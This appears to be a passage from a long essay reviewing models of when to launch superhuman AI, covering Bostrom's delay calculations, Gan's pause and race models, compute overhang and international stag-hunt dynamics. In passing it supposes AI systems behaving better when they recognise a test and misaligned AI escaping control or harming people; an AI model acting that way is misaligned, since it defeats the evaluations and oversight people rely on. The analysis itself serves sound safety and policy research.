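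The best delay can still end in a very dangerous launch. In Bostrom's model, if the risk of killing everyone falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19 per cent. Someone who starts at 50 per cent would therefore wait nine years.

### The death rate in the model is too high for short delays

Bostrom assumes that people die at a constant 2.5 per cent a year. This gives the correct average remaining lifespan of 40 years, but it puts too many deaths in the near future, because most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. About 7 per cent of people die in the first three years of his model, compared with a little over 2 per cent at the present death rate.

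The death rate during the delay matters more for the timing of a launch than the average over a lifetime. Lowering the death rate in Bostrom's formula from 2.5 to 0.75 per cent raises the best delay from eight months to about 11 years, if the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. The true figure would be slightly lower, because the death rate rises as people age during the delay. But even someone who cares only about people now alive, and accepts all of Bostrom's other assumptions, should wait much longer in this case than his table indicates.

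Medical progress could also lower the death rate before anyone launches superhuman AI. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that, within five years, slows age-related decline by 90 per cent. People might then wait 50 years for AI to become safer, with fewer deaths than ten years would bring at today's death rate. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superhuman AI is several decades away. He does not estimate how likely it is, so his main results compare superhuman AI with a world in which medicine does not improve.

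### Impatience, better lives and the worse off

Bostrom next uses a discount rate to represent people who care less about years in the distant future. At 3 per cent, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. Discounting reduces the gain from success far more than the loss from failure, because most of the 1,400 years are far away. An ordinary remaining life is then worth about 18 years and the 1,400-year life about 33. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never drops from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent.

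Delays also become longer. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best choice changes from an immediate launch to a wait of 29 years. Some of the longer results have little meaning for people now alive, such as the 612-year delay the formula gives when the starting risk is 80 per cent and falls by 0.1 per cent a year.

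The best delay is shorter if life would be better after the launch. If people would enjoy life twice as much in a world with safe superhuman AI, the delay falls from 11.3 years to 6.7, and if they would enjoy it ten times as much, it falls to 4.1. But even for an infinitely good future, people in this example should wait while the risk is above 34 per cent, because waiting still raises their overall chance of reaching that future. If the gap in quality is large enough, impatience also begins to shorten the best delay, because people want the better life to start soon.

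Many people would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them, even if winning also paid $10,000. Bostrom allows for this by valuing each additional year of life less than the one before, at a rate taken from health economics research. When life after the launch is twice as good, this raises the best delay in the same example from 6.7 to 8.4 years. The risk at launch is still about 21 per cent.

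The best time to launch also differs between people. If the starting risk is 20 per cent and halves every year, the table gives a delay of 2.6 years. For a seriously ill person with a 10 per cent yearly risk of death, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of eight months. A healthy 20-year-old's yearly risk of death is already as low as superhuman AI is supposed to make it, so launching this year instead of next would not add to their life expectancy. As long as research keeps lowering the transition risk, life expectancy gives young people no reason to hurry until their health begins to decline.

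Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch fails, more to gain if it succeeds, and often less time to wait. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

Bostrom rejects the view that the young deserve priority because they have most to lose from a rash launch and the old have already had a full life, though he admits that it would make the best delay significantly longer. He suspects that life after 70 seems less valuable mainly because of the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superhuman AI might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent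 health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that they would accept a risk to their grandchildren to do so.

He does consider people's concern for their relatives. A grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may prefer an earlier one for her sake, and he thinks the two effects roughly cancel out.

### Counting future generations

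The result changes if people who do not yet exist also count. Extinction would kill the present generation and prevent all later ones from existing, while a delay would use up only a small part of a very long future. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom showed that from this impersonal perspective, even very long delays in technological development could be worthwhile if they made existential catastrophe less likely.

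If civilisation could last for a billion years and every year is equally valuable, losing one percentage point of the chance of that future is as bad as losing ten million years from it. A delay of a century would be well worthwhile if it lowered the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, which is equivalent to gaining ten thousand years.

But besides the deaths of individuals, waiting leaves civilisation itself exposed to other dangers. The stopping rule therefore still applies, with m as the yearly risk to civilisation. In the first example, this gave a delay of 18 years. The impersonal perspective supports delays of centuries only if the background risk is very small or safety research is very slow.

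Carlsmith accepts that a delay would postpone both the benefits of safe superhuman AI for people alive today and the protection it could give civilisation against other dangers. He still thinks that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably use a lot of capability restraint, especially as it approached the most powerful systems. He particularly emphasises "building the brakes", giving people the ability to slow down if stronger evidence shows that they need to. This ability is useful even to people who do not yet know whether to use it.

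Carlsmith also says that as people learn more, the available forms of restraint could stop being worthwhile even while a significant risk of misalignment remains. His main concern is the side effects of real restrictions, such as concentrated power. The stopping rule leads to the same conclusion more simply, because under it people launch before the risk reaches zero.

Giving future generations even a little weight changes Bostrom's results considerably. In the earlier case, where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, existing people maximise their life expectancy by waiting 9.4 years and launching with a risk of 19 per cent. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 20 years and launch with a risk of about 6 per cent. According to the model, nearly two in five of them would die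 during the wait.

In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), Charles Jones models a planner who decides how long to run an AI that makes everyone richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The total risk therefore grows for as long as the AI runs, whereas in Bostrom's model people face the risk once, at launch. A risk of 1 per cent a year, for example, adds up to 33 per cent over 40 years.

According to Bostrom's summary, the best length of time in Jones's model depends heavily on how quickly additional wealth stops improving people's lives. If a rich society gains little from becoming richer, it should not risk much for more growth. But if the AI also reduces mortality, the planner can accept a much larger total risk, because extra years of life keep their value when extra consumption does not. In both Jones's model and Bostrom's, large risks look acceptable mainly when AI is expected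 to make people live much longer.

### The dispute over whose interests count

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for limiting the analysis to people now alive, which surprised him because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to promote concern for the distant future. Bostrom says he is only working out what one perspective implies, but Häggström considers this a way of avoiding responsibility for a reckless conclusion. He argues that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish now and what they postpone, particularly if a catastrophe may come before the postponed part appears.

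Commenters on the online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised similar objections. One compared the person-affecting view to that of someone willing to kill anyone who stands in the way of their goal. The commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned the same way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

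The comparison with earlier generations is weaker than it looks. In Bostrom's simplest model, a 1 per cent chance of another 1,400 years is worth 14 years on average, so people with 40 years left should refuse the gamble. Most past promises of immortality had a far smaller chance of success. The objection is stronger at a 5 per cent chance, which is worth 70 years on average, because the model then favours taking the gamble on behalf of everyone who might ever have lived afterwards.

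Bostrom replied that he does not regard the person-affecting view as correct all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, or deserve some weight in a "moral parliament", a method of making decisions by weighing several ethical theories, so he considers it worth studying separately. He added that his older papers adopted an impersonal view that is even further from how governments make decisions.

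This is a reasonable defence of writing the paper, and he says in his conclusions that they imply no particular policy. But as the commenter pointed out, some of the most memorable sentences leave out the condition. The paper says that surgery is the appropriate comparison for superhuman AI, without adding that this holds only if future generations do not count. A policymaker who remembers the comparison may easily forget the assumption behind it.

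Another disagreement concerns what existing people want. Jan Kulveit, who also commented on the paper, objected that it measures only the length and quality of people's lives, when many people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, or want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He replied that concern for children favours a later launch, that concern for parents favours an earlier one, and that AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better. He set aside the wish for the world to survive as a matter for the impersonal analysis that he had postponed.

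That last answer is a large concession, because if living people care about humanity's survival, that concern belongs in a calculation of their own interests, whatever anyone thinks about the interests of the unborn. The example in which people give up a tenth of their life expectancy suggests that including this concern could double the delay.

Commenters disagreed about how strong this concern is. One argued that it must be weak, because people are having fewer children and political debate is almost entirely about the living. This commenter also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked most directly. The other side pointed to nuclear waste rules that cover centuries into the future, and predicted that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they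 died. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on the present population than on such precautions, and often leave debts to their successors.

Häggström guesses that the average person would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, but he offers no survey to support this. The findings of Schubert and colleagues do not refute his guess, since someone who does not see extinction as uniquely bad may still refuse to risk their own death. A direct survey could help settle this part of the dispute, though people's answers might depend on whether they believed such long lives were possible.

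Häggström's most practical complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority before they launch superhuman AI. Bostrom had addressed a similar point in his reply to Kulveit. He said that the heart patient makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can inform that decision no matter who has the right to make it.

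The comparison with surgery fails here because billions of patients would have to undergo the same operation at the same time. Bostrom's own analysis suggests that the old and ill would want it sooner than the young and healthy. The average benefit does not settle whether one group may impose the risk on the other, and the delay that is best on average may be quite different from the one people would agree to.

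The calculation also treats death as the worst possible result. Cappelen and colleagues worried that a powerful AI might enslave or torture people instead of killing them. If that were likely enough, building the AI could leave people worse off than dead, and the acceptable risk would fall sharply. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned AI might not kill everybody, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than his figures for extinction suggest.

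### The missing rate of safety progress

All of these models need a value for s, but nobody seems to have measured it. Bostrom instead tries rates from zero to 99 per cent a year and says that some of them may be unrealistically extreme. Measuring s would require at least two reliable estimates of the transition risk, one before and one after a period of research, and no reliable method yet exists for making even one.

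Researchers could count papers or improvements on safety benchmarks, but neither shows by how much the chance of a catastrophe has fallen. As Ren and colleagues found, scores on some safety benchmarks mostly rise with general capability. A rate measured on present systems might also be wrong for superhuman ones. (Bostrom expects it to change once researchers have the finished system to study, which affects his advice on when to pause.)

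The next table keeps the starting risk at 20 per cent and varies both unknowns in the basic rule.

| Background risk (m) | Best delay if s is 5% a year | If s is 20% a year | If s is 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 46 years | 18 years | 9 years |
| 0.75% a year | 9 years | 9 years | 5 years |
| 2.5% a year | Launch now | 3 years | 3 years |

Even if someone is sure that only living people count and that 2.5 per cent is the right death rate, the best choice in this table could be to launch now or in three years. Someone who wants to protect civilisation has reason to wait in every column, but the delay needed might be anywhere from 9 to 46 years. The models can therefore show which assumptions would justify a particular delay, but they can't determine when to launch.

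Bostrom suggests that a policy that responds to evidence could replace a fixed launch date. In one version of his model, the initial risk is one of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, and nobody knows which. Developers test the system each time research has cut its risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment. They launch sooner if the system keeps passing than if it keeps failing.

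Testing improved the expected outcome in all eight scenarios Bostrom tried. In one, it shortened the average delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and in another it lengthened the delay from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowered the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. Bostrom emphasises that these gains depend on decision-makers accepting the results. They also depend on the system not behaving better when it recognises a test.

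A policy that responds to evidence could also delay the launch for too long. Bostrom compares a decision-mawho keeps postponing it to a swimmer who decides to go into cold water but hesitates at the edge. Each time the date arrives, another short delay seems sensible. This can happen even if every decision-maker is consistent, because the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, and others will have replaced them by the time they grow old.

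The tests in his model can usually tell a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but they cannot reliably tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. In the first example, where m is 2.5 per cent, that is almost exactly the difference between a system that should launch today and one that needs three more years of work.

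## Whether to delay early or late

The basic rule for when to launch superhuman AI assumes that safety research lowers the transition risk at a steady rate. Under that assumption, a year of waiting has the same effect whether it comes now or just before launch. If research goes faster at some stages than at others, people who can delay for only a limited time have to choose when to do it.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) set out several positions that people still hold on whether to delay early or late. She complained that people worried about AI usually dismissed slowing it down without much thought. She tentatively guessed that slowing would help, but she knew of no decisive analysis of the timing and thought the arguments could go either way.

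### Saving the delay for the end

One position in Grace's essay is that the ability to slow down is limited, so a developer with a year's lead over its rivals can use that year only once. If safety research works better on more advanced systems, the developer should get as close to dangerous AI as it can before stopping to do that research. The systems it studies will then resemble the dangerous ones, and it can use them as research assistants.

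*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* models this in two phases. In Phase 1, nobody has a superhuman system yet, so researchers have to work on weaker predecessors. Phase 2 begins when such a system is technically ready and lasts as long as people choose to hold back its release. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can then test the real system, followed by slower progress as they use up the easier discoveries. He divides the pause into four stages, which the table illustrates with invented rates and a risk of 40 per cent when Phase 2 begins.

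| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end | Points removed per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year of Phase 1 | 1 year | 10% | 40% | 0.4 |
| 2a: very rapid progress | 3 months | 90% | 22% | 5.8 |
| 2b: fast progress | 1 year | 50% | 11% | 0.9 |
| 2c: about the Phase 1 rate | 3 years | 10% | 8% | 0.08 |
| 2d: very slow progress | No limit | 2% | Falls slowly | 0.01 at first |

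In this example, a month at the start of the pause removes about 16 times as much risk as a month just before the pause. With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, the optimal launch under the basic rule is at the end of stage 2b, after 15 months. His own results for most scenarios are similar, with pauses of months or a few years.

In Bostrom's model, people can also shorten Phase 1, and in many of his scenarios they should. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the risk is 60 per cent today and two developers both plan to launch in six years. The first takes all six years to build the system and releases it at once, with a risk of 32 per cent. The second builds it in four years and nine months and spends the other 15 months in stages 2a and 2b, which brings the risk down to 10 per cent.

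In his model, all the danger comes at launch. A developer who follows the advice must therefore be able to train and study a superhuman system without losing control of it, and must actually stop when the time comes.

### Reasons to slow down sooner

A developer who hurries may find that it can no longer pause, because competitors are too close or investors and governments are too committed. In the example, finishing early and launching immediately carries a risk of 36 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for going slowly. Even so, hurrying gives the lower average risk if the chance of the later pause is above about 17 per cent. This threshold is low because the example assumes such a large windfall. If safety research progressed no faster in Phase 2, hurrying would gain nothing.

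The reference site AISafety.info summarizes Christiano's view in *Would a slowdown in AI capabilities development decrease existential risk?* He thinks slowing down now is probably good, but that it matters more whether people can slow down later, when AI is more dangerous. An early slowdown could make a later one either easier or harder. Bostrom worries that people will conclude an early pause was pointless and refuse to pause again. Grace is more hopeful. She points out how quickly people changed their minds in February 2020 as evidence about the coronavirus grew, and thinks a single extra year might give the public time to demand more. If she is right, an early slowdown could increase people's willingness to slow down again, so comparing that willingness to a fixed budget is misleading.

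Some research also takes many years, however many people work on it. According to *Would a slowdown in AI capabilities development decrease existential risk?*, Soares argues that basic theory is hard to divide among researchers, because one person may need years or decades to develop a new idea. A large team that starts in the last few months cannot make up for this. Knowledge gained early is also useful for longer, since it can protect every system that developers build afterwards.

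Finally, waiting may become more dangerous as AI improves. Bostrom suggests that systems just short of superhuman could help more people make biological weapons, run swarms of armed drones or push governments towards war. He takes this as a reason to keep the final pause short, though in his model, doubling the death rate during Phase 2 shortened the best pause only modestly. The increasing danger is also a reason to do more of the waiting early, while the available AI is less capable.

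This argument applies only to dangers that grow with AI capability. Engineered pandemics, for example, might become more likely each year because laboratory techniques spread regardless of AI progress. A year's delay would then add the same exposure whether it came early or late, since it would move the launch back by a year either way. Such a rising background risk is a reason to delay less overall.

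### When danger arises before the launch

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company whose AI could cause a catastrophe during development as well as at the end. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and has proposed ways to slow it. These numbers are judgements rather than measurements.

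The model begins with the first AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with one that beats top human experts at virtually all mental work. Getting from the first to the second takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI. The company uses half of its computing power for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months, and better models speed up the capability research. As a result, half of the progress and about three-quarters of the risk come in the last three months.

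The danger in any month depends on three things:

monthly danger = (danger of running the present model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

In Bostrom's terms, the first danger is a state risk and the second is a step risk. Without safety research, slower development would therefore increase the first and leave the total of the second unchanged. Both dangers halve each time S, the stock of safety knowledge, rises by about 0.69. At the usual level of effort, a month of safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger.

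A short pause lets the company learn without advancing, but the present model keeps running. The value of an extra month is therefore

value = m × A − w

where m is the rate at which research lowers later danger, A is the total danger still ahead and w is the monthly danger of the present model. Gan measures danger on a scale where a total of H means a catastrophe with probability 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 per cent risk corresponds to 1.386. At the start, a month is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, roughly a twelfth of the total. The value falls as development continues and becomes negative just before month 16. By then the present model is so dangerous, and so little danger lies ahead, that waiting does more harm than the research prevents.

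This calculation assumes that research is equally productive throughout and that old knowledge stays useful. Gan then relaxes both assumptions and finds the exact condition for waiting. If the company can insert one pause of fixed length, a later start is better than an earlier one only when

extra protection after the later start > protection lost between the two dates + increase in danger during the pause itself

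More productive research raises the left side, and so does knowledge that would have become outdated if the company had acquired it sooner. To see how much these effects matter, Gan inserts a 12-month pause that moves all computing power from capability research to safety research. Safety knowledge then grows only 2.16 times as fast as usual, because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. After the pause, the company resumes development at its original pace.

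| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Better research tools alone do not justify waiting in this scenario, even when they triple productivity. Waiting helps noticeably only if early knowledge also becomes outdated, and then by only three percentage points. Starting too early is therefore a small mistake in all four cases, but starting too late can be a serious one. In the first case, a pause that begins after about month 17 increases the risk.

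A regulator who limits the danger in any single month has less freedom over when the pause starts. Under the assumptions in the last row and a limit of about 14 per cent a month, the pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, the knowledge does not protect the final models well enough, and if it starts later, the company has already broken the limit. With the stricter limit in Gan's main scenario, about 5 per cent a month, no 12-month pause of this kind is enough.

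Gan therefore considers a stronger policy, in which the company puts all its computing power into safety for the first year. Its computing power quadruples over that year, so it can then repeat its original development path with an eighth of the total instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At the assumed productivity of safety research, this lowers the risk of catastrophe to 2 per cent. If the research is only 69 per cent as productive, the risk is 8 per cent and the company only just stays within the monthly limit. Below 57 per cent, no policy could stay within that limit without delaying development by more than a year. Under the stronger policy, customers would receive no service for 30 months and would lose 13 per cent of the value they would otherwise have received over five years.

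### How far the two models disagree

The earliest possible pause in Gan's model begins when AI can already automate software engineering, so the model gives no direct support for a pause today. Bostrom's preferred pause begins when superhuman AI is ready for release. Someone could accept both views and still race until AI can automate software engineering, although Gan's results would then favour pausing.

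The remaining disagreement is mostly about what happens to the most advanced AI system during a pause. Bostrom assumes that its developer can keep it from doing harm until release. In Gan's model, the system remains dangerous throughout the pause, even in the version where customers receive no service. If a company could safely lock away its latest system, w would be close to zero and a late pause would look much better. But researchers need to run the system to study it, and Bostrom expects the windfall to come from that research.

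Gan's results also depend on a generous assumption about early research. The AI Futures Project judged that a strict safety regime could lower the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan estimates the productivity of safety research by treating this regime as a 12-month pause at the beginning. An early pause therefore works well in the model partly because Gan chose the numbers on the assumption that it would. If research during that pause taught people little about later systems, the productivity estimate would be far too high.

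The best time to start the delay also depends on other assumptions. If development takes 36 months instead of 18 and half of the early knowledge becomes outdated, it moves from month 2.1 to month 21.3. Late delay also looks better if AI remains dangerous after the 18 months, because knowledge gained near the end can still protect people afterwards. In the main scenario, the danger stops at that point.

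Slowing down can raise the risk if safety research achieves nothing. One rule in Gan's comparison cuts capability research to about 8 per cent of computing power, which lengthens development by a year. When safety research is useless, this rule adds 5.4 percentage points to the risk, because the company spends more time running dangerous models.

### Overhang

In the earlier arithmetic, a pause adds its full length to the time left if development resumes at the old rate from the old level. This condition fails if there is an overhang, meaning that unused computing power builds up during the pause. Suppose the computing power available for training would normally grow fivefold a year, and governments freeze the scale of training for two years. If companies keep building data centres, they could have up to 25 times as much computing power when the freeze ends as when it began. A company could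 then skip the intermediate models it would otherwise have built and go straight to a later one.

Suppose a two-year freeze begins when AI capability is 15 points below the catastrophe threshold and normally rises by 15 points a year. Without the freeze, AI would reach the threshold in 12 months. If companies make up all the lost progress in the six months after the freeze, capability rises five times as fast as before and reaches the threshold in less than two and a half months. The freeze then delays the danger by only about 14 months. It also leaves researchers much less time with systems just below the threshold, the ones that supporters of a late delay most want to study.

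This is close to a worst case, because developers with more hardware would still lack some of what they would have learned from the intermediate models. But AISafety.info warns that a limit on model size might push researchers to look for better algorithms instead, which would add to the burst when the limit ended. Bostrom's extreme case is a pause that lasts until people can run dangerous AI on ordinary consumer hardware, when nobody could control it.

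Grace mentions the opposite strategy, which is to make progress as soon as it becomes possible. If hardware spending grows at a fixed rate, faster progress now may leave less room for rapid progress later. People would then reach powerful AI at about the same date, but would spend more of the time before then with advanced systems that are not yet catastrophic. The strategy depends on that fixed rate, and faster progress may also raise spending. Habryka and Christiano both thought that ChatGPT's release had attracted extra investment.

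In Gan's model, a fast restart after a pause can reduce risk. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five percentage points, because the company returns with more computing power and spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. A pause that starts in about month 13 or later raises the risk instead. The benefit also depends on assuming that the danger of advancing rises only in proportion to speed. If a company that moves twice as fast makes more than twice as many dangerous mistakes per month, the benefit shrinks and may disappear.

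One reply to the overhang argument is that investment would fall during a freeze. If companies expected that they couldn't train larger models, they might buy fewer chips. If computing power doubled each year instead of growing fivefold, there would be four times as much after two years instead of 25 times as much. But companies also buy chips to serve customers, and they can use many of those chips for training. Gan's model assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the rules are, which the paper lists as a limitation.

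Governments could also lift the limit in steps. Suppose that after the freeze they let the computing power used for training grow tenfold each year, while the amount available still grows fivefold. The gap between the two halves every year and closes in a little over four and a half years. If capability rises by an equal amount each time computing power doubles, progress is then about 40 per cent faster than before the freeze, instead of five times as fast. Gan's policy of repeating the original path with a smaller share of computing power is stricter, because it allows no catching up.

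Both plans need somebody to enforce limits long after the freeze ends. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project worries most that an international agreement might end with a large overhang of unused computing power, followed by very rapid progress. A government that can impose a freeze but expects to lose control when it ends should be more concerned about overhang than one that can manage how development resumes.

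### How a badly run pause can do harm

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists overhang among 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Development might also continue in secret or in less cooperative countries. A national security exemption might move it into the military, where there would be less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Countries that had agreed to stop might cheat or accuse one another of cheating, and the attention to AI's strategic importance might intensify the competition.

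Other harms would affect safety work and politics. Badly designed rules could keep people busy with paperwork while the real dangers remained. If campaigners demanded a pause, failed to get one and no disaster followed, people might ignore their later warnings. AI companies might unite to play down the risks, and some opponents of AI might turn to violence. Bostrom also worries about economic recession, longer exposure to dangers that better AI could have reduced, an enforcement system that makes governments more totalitarian, and a temporary pause that becomes permanent.

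Grace doubts two of these. She finds the fear of a permanent halt hard to understand, since she expects any delay to be finite by default. She also thinks regulators don't need to understand AI well to slow it down, because badly aimed rules often slow things by accident. That answers the worry that ignorant regulators would achieve nothing, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants a short pause at a particular stage, because rules that slow AI at random might also slow safety research or use up a developer's lead too early.

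No single pause would have every problem on Bostrom's list, since one that drives development underground is unlikely to also end it forever. He prefers that a leading developer pause while it is still ahead, which requires no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, which might be long enough for his stage 2a but not for the year he suggests for stage 2b.

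A government moratorium could last longer, but it brings more of the political dangers and might continue after it is no longer needed. Bostrom thinks rules that allow a release once a system meets safety standards might be better in theory, though officials would struggle to write precise enough standards. A worldwide ban without military exemptions could keep the work from moving into the armed forces, but it is the option most likely to become permanent. If the United States and China are in a close race, he suggests a more limited agreement in which both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest data centres are idle.

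## Rivals, leaks and catching up during a delay

Bostrom's heart patient has only one surgeon, but several AI developers are close to the frontier. A safety measure protects people only from the systems it covers, so a company that doesn't monitor its models carefully can still endanger everyone, even if another company does.

Suppose the leading company's best model scores 165 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a rival's scores 160. Both improve by 15 points a year and become dangerous at 180, so the leader's model reaches that threshold in 12 months and the rival's in 16. If better monitoring raises the leader's threshold to 185, the first danger comes four months later. Improving the leader's monitoring again to raise its threshold to 190 adds no further delay, because the rival's model still reaches 180 in month 16.

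A measure that only the leader uses can therefore add no more time than the leader's lead over its rivals. Measures that rivals copy, such as cheap, published alignment methods, can add more, as can public defences, which work against any developer's AI.

### Burning a lead

A company that burns its lead on safety research faces the same limit. The leader in the example could stop at 165 and do four months of research before the rival caught up. If it waited longer, the rival would have the most capable system, and the leader's caution would no longer determine when the danger arrives. Carlsmith adds that if everyone races, even to gain a lead they plan to burn, nobody may have much of a lead.

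Current leads in AI capability look short. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability. The ten best, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other. The frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so the tenth model was four to five months behind the first. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

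A leader might have longer than this. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up ideas the leader has already developed. When the leader stops, there is less and less left to pick up, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by itself. If its own research proceeds at a constant speed,

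catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

where u is the follower's progress from the leader's ideas divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. A follower that gets four-fifths of its progress from the leader has a u of 4 and needs about 12 months to make up a six-month lag. One that relies entirely on its own research needs only six. Nobody has measured this share, however. Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's judgement that catching up would take roughly 12 months.

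In Gan's main scenario, the risk of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader pauses for 12 months and spends the time on safety research. Both figures assume that all danger ends when the first country completes its development, perhaps because that country then protects everyone else. If the follower continues until it also completes its development, the pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent.

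A safety rule that works in one country can also backfire when another is racing. When only the leader is considered, a monthly limit on risk lowers the chance that its AI will cause a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent. When the follower is racing too, the same limit raises the global risk from 80 to 97 per cent. The limit slows the leader most near the end, when its models are most dangerous, which gives a less careful follower time to reach the same level.

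### Two countries and a stag hunt

A leader can wait longer than its rivals need to catch up only if they wait too. Many people see AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, so they doubt that governments would agree to this. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith, drawing on Grace's essay, thinks the situation may be more hopeful than that.

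In his example, a country that rushes to build superhuman AI while its rival holds back has a 50 per cent risk of causing extinction. If humanity survives, that country shapes the world order. If the rival builds it first, the risk is 60 per cent and the rival shapes the order. If neither rushes, the risk is 10 per cent and the order is somewhere in between.

The country's best choice depends on how much it cares about who is in charge. Suppose, using invented figures, that it values survival under its own order at 100, under its rival's at 40 and under the mixed order at 70, and that it has an even chance of winning if both rush. Multiplying each value by the chance of survival gives the country's expected results.

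| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 63 | 16 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 33 |

The country does better by matching its rival, whether the rival holds back or rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare each if they hunt alone. With these numbers, the country should hold back if it is at least 57 per cent sure that its rival will. Carlsmith therefore warns that predicting a race can help cause one.

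The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma again if the country sees its rival's victory as nearly as bad as extinction. If the mixed order is worth the average of the other two, this happens when survival under the rival's order is worth less than about a ninth of survival under the country's own. The country also has reason to hold back only if doing so makes AI much safer. With the other values in the table unchanged, it would rush if the risk without a race were above about 29 per cent, rather than 10 per cent.

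The case for restraint is stronger if two rushed projects could each cause extinction independently. People would then have a 20 per cent chance of surviving both, and the country's result when both rush would drop from 33 to 14. The country would do better to hold back even if its rival rushed.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also argues that a race to superhuman AI is a "trust dilemma", in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether both sides are racing. It argues that only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and might goad Beijing into joining one.

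These arguments depend on governments recognising the danger. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that doesn't believe in alignment risk may race regardless of what its rival does, and may see no benefit in a joint slowdown.

### Catching up with less computing power

Inspectors can look for large data centres, but a secret project could catch up by finding ways to train AI with less computing power. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the rival starts with algorithms as good as the leader's and the leader makes no further progress,

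catch-up time = halving time × log₂(leader's computing power ÷ rival's)

If the computing power needed halves every 8 months, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power needs about 3.3 halvings to catch up, or a little over two years. A rival with a hundredth needs almost four and a half years. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months. Epoch AI later estimated that the computing power needed falls sixfold each year, which is faster than even the 5-month halving time.

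| Rate of algorithmic progress | Rival with a tenth of the computing power | Rival with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| Need halves every 14 months | 47 months | 93 months |
| Need halves every 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| Need halves every 5 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| Need falls sixfold a year | 15 months | 31 months |

Ho and colleagues say their newer estimates are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. One direct method of calculating the rate gave results from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but they consider that method unreliable. At tenfold a year, the rival with a tenth of the computing power would catch up in 12 months.

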